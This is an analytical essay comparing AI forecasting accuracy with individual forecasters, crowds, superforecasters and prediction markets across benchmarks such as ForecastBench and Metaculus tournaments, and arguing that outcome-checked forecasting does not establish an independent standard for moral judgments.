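ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects probability forecasts for events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and the other half are generated from data series such as stock prices. In *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), the best models did about as well as the median forecast of members of the public. They did significantly worse than the median of superforecasters, people with a record of success in forecasting tournaments. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.121 for the public, 0.096 for the superforecasters and 0.136 for the best model without access to a crowd's forecasts. With that access, the best model scored 0.122.

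Both human scores are for median forecasts, not for typical individuals. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* called it unfair to compare a single model with a crowd's median. Pooled forecasts usually beat most of the individual forecasts in them, so a model that equalled the public's median in 2024 was probably already better than a typical member of the public. By October 2025, the public's median had fallen from second to 22nd place on the leaderboard, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by the forecasting website Metaculus and others.

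The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, ranks people and AI systems ("bots") individually. In spring 2026, a bot that Metaculus built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd in a field that included 1,130 people. It also came 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it below the middle of that group. Points accumulate over questions, so the bot outranked most entrants partly by answering more of them.

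### The first AI win in a Metaculus Cup

Bots from specialist developers have done better. Mantic, a British startup's bot, came eighth of 549 in the summer 2025 Cup and was the first bot to reach the top ten, according to a press report quoted in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). On 5 September 2026, a bot won a seasonal Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Its developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours on it and beat four startups. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

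The bot therefore beat the best individual in that field. The article doesn't report whether it also beat the community prediction, Metaculus's median of all forecasters' answers, weighted toward recent ones. The community prediction is usually hard to beat, and according to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*, it has ranked in the top ten on the site's overall leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. Without the community prediction's score for the summer, the Cup result supports the claim that an AI beat every individual entrant, but not that it beat their aggregate.

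The human entrants were also not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and whoever finishes first among hundreds in one season has probably had some luck. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, likens recent Cup placings to exhibition results.

### Models against the crowd

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) made an early claim that language models could match a human crowd. It pooled the forecasts of twelve models on 31 Metaculus questions and found the pool's accuracy statistically indistinguishable from the crowd's. Because this compares two aggregates, it doesn't show that any single model matched the crowd.

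The study also used few questions. If the difference between the two crowds' scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, the average gap would have to exceed about 0.07 to be detectable, which is nearly three times the gap between the public and the superforecasters on ForecastBench. *AI forecasting in 2026* also cites critics who worry that information from after the forecasting date leaked into the study.

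The same review describes a system by Phan and colleagues that scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). The system originally scored 0.0999 and beat the crowd only after the researchers recalibrated its probabilities but not the crowd's. It did not beat the crowd on a different set of questions.

A prediction market's price is another kind of aggregate because it combines the judgments of many traders. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, forecast all 104 matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. The four picked the same most likely result in 92 percent of matches, so pooling their forecasts would probably have changed little.

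ForecastBench supplies a market price with each of its market questions, which allows a stricter test. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Forecasters were at a disadvantage, because the comparison used the price on the day forecasts were due and they had seen a price ten days older. But on the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no higher than they would have by submitting the older price unchanged.

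ForecastBench's own standard models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where higher is better and always answering 50 percent scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.93. A model can therefore score well on these questions mostly because it was given the human crowd's answer.

Models may also still trail Metaculus's crowd. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that they could pass the community prediction by April. On a later leaderboard in Metaculus's *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, the top-scoring model, Claude Opus 5, has 15.92 points. Two higher scores, 24.43 and 34.15, are probably those of the community and of Metaculus's best forecasters. If so, the projection was too optimistic for models using the site's standard prompt, though custom bots may do better.

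### Models against the best forecasters together

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The leading system, from Cassi AI, combines several models and searches for current information. It ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no system had done before. The institute notes that the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than superiority.

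The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions. On market questions, the benchmark adjusts for this by subtracting the market's Brier score from each forecaster's. By Dominus's calculation, Cassi beat the market by 0.022 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017, but the superforecasters' figure comes from only 57 questions. Each lead would be statistically significant if it were the only one tested. Dominus defends testing the two separately on the grounds that other people had singled them out before the analysis.

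Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Taking the median of separate forecasts is one way to aggregate the best forecasters, and a team that has exchanged evidence may do better. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

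Metaculus tests models against a live team. In spring 2026, ten of its Pro Forecasters, chosen for their track records, answered 99 questions that the bots also answered. They could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which were hidden from the bots. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If an event happens, the bot team's score on such a question is

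100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

On a yes-or-no question, the bots score −20 if they give the actual outcome a probability of about 49 percent when the Pros give it 60 percent. They score −1.25 if they give it just over 59 percent. The Pros still won in spring 2026, but their lead was no longer statistically significant.

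Individually, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot, and two bots outscored the tenth, Metaculus reports. Yet the combined bots nearly matched the combined Pros, possibly because the Pros had already read one another's forecasts, so combining them cancelled fewer errors. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team. Groups of two to ten bots scored around −2, but larger groups did worse as weaker bots joined.

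### Predicting the results of studies

Completed experiments also provide outcomes for checking predictions. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond to each version of a survey and calculated the predicted effects from its answers. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, about the same as for the pooled predictions of human forecasters. It was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, which could not have been in the training data.

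This comparison is with an aggregate, and the answer key doesn't come from the forecasters. The subject is also close to that of the moral surveys, because the outcomes are people's answers. But the correlation doesn't show whether the predicted effects were the right size, and an experiment on whether a message increases support for a policy measures persuasion, not whether the policy is good.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 171 neuroscientists on 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts. Each pair contained a real abstract and a version with altered results, and each neuroscientist judged three pairs. Three versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, picked the real abstract slightly more often than the experts did. When the researchers combined the judgments and gave more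 weight to confident ones, adding a human improved every team of models. The humans were less accurate on average, but they found different items difficult. Mixed groups had a similar advantage in estimating everyday norms. A model can therefore outperform individual experts and still lack useful information that they have.

### From forecasts to moral judgments

These results show that a model can beat individual forecasters without beating their aggregate. In the spring 2026 tournament, two bots beat one of the Pros, but no bot beat the Pro team. On ForecastBench, models probably passed the typical member of the public by 2024. The claim that they match the superforecasters' median dates from 2026 and is still disputed. Researchers can test that claim only because they score the forecasts against outcomes.

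*AI forecasting in 2026* describes how Metaculus researchers optimised a prompt for GPT-4.1 by comparing its forecasts with the community prediction instead of with outcomes. The new prompt beat the original by that measure, but in live forecasting on about 350 questions in autumn 2025, it averaged 2.76 points per question against outcomes, compared with 4.71 for the original. The reversal may be partly luck, and the optimised version came seventh among Metaculus's 65 bots the next spring. Still, a moral benchmark that uses the respondents' aggregate as its answer key could not have revealed such a reversal, because it has no outcomes to check.

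Forecasting questions can be checked against outcomes, but this does not imply that moral questions have an independent standard. For example, one could ask forecasters whether a survey in 2030 will find that most Americans think eating meat is wrong. The survey would show what Americans think, but it would give someone who believes the majority is mistaken no reason to change her mind.

The results also don't show that skill in prediction carries over to moral judgment. It may not carry over fully even to other kinds of forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Moral judgment often depends on such predictions, because whether a policy is right depends partly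 on its likely effects. But two people can agree on how many families a dam would displace and how many homes it would power, and still disagree about whether to build it.
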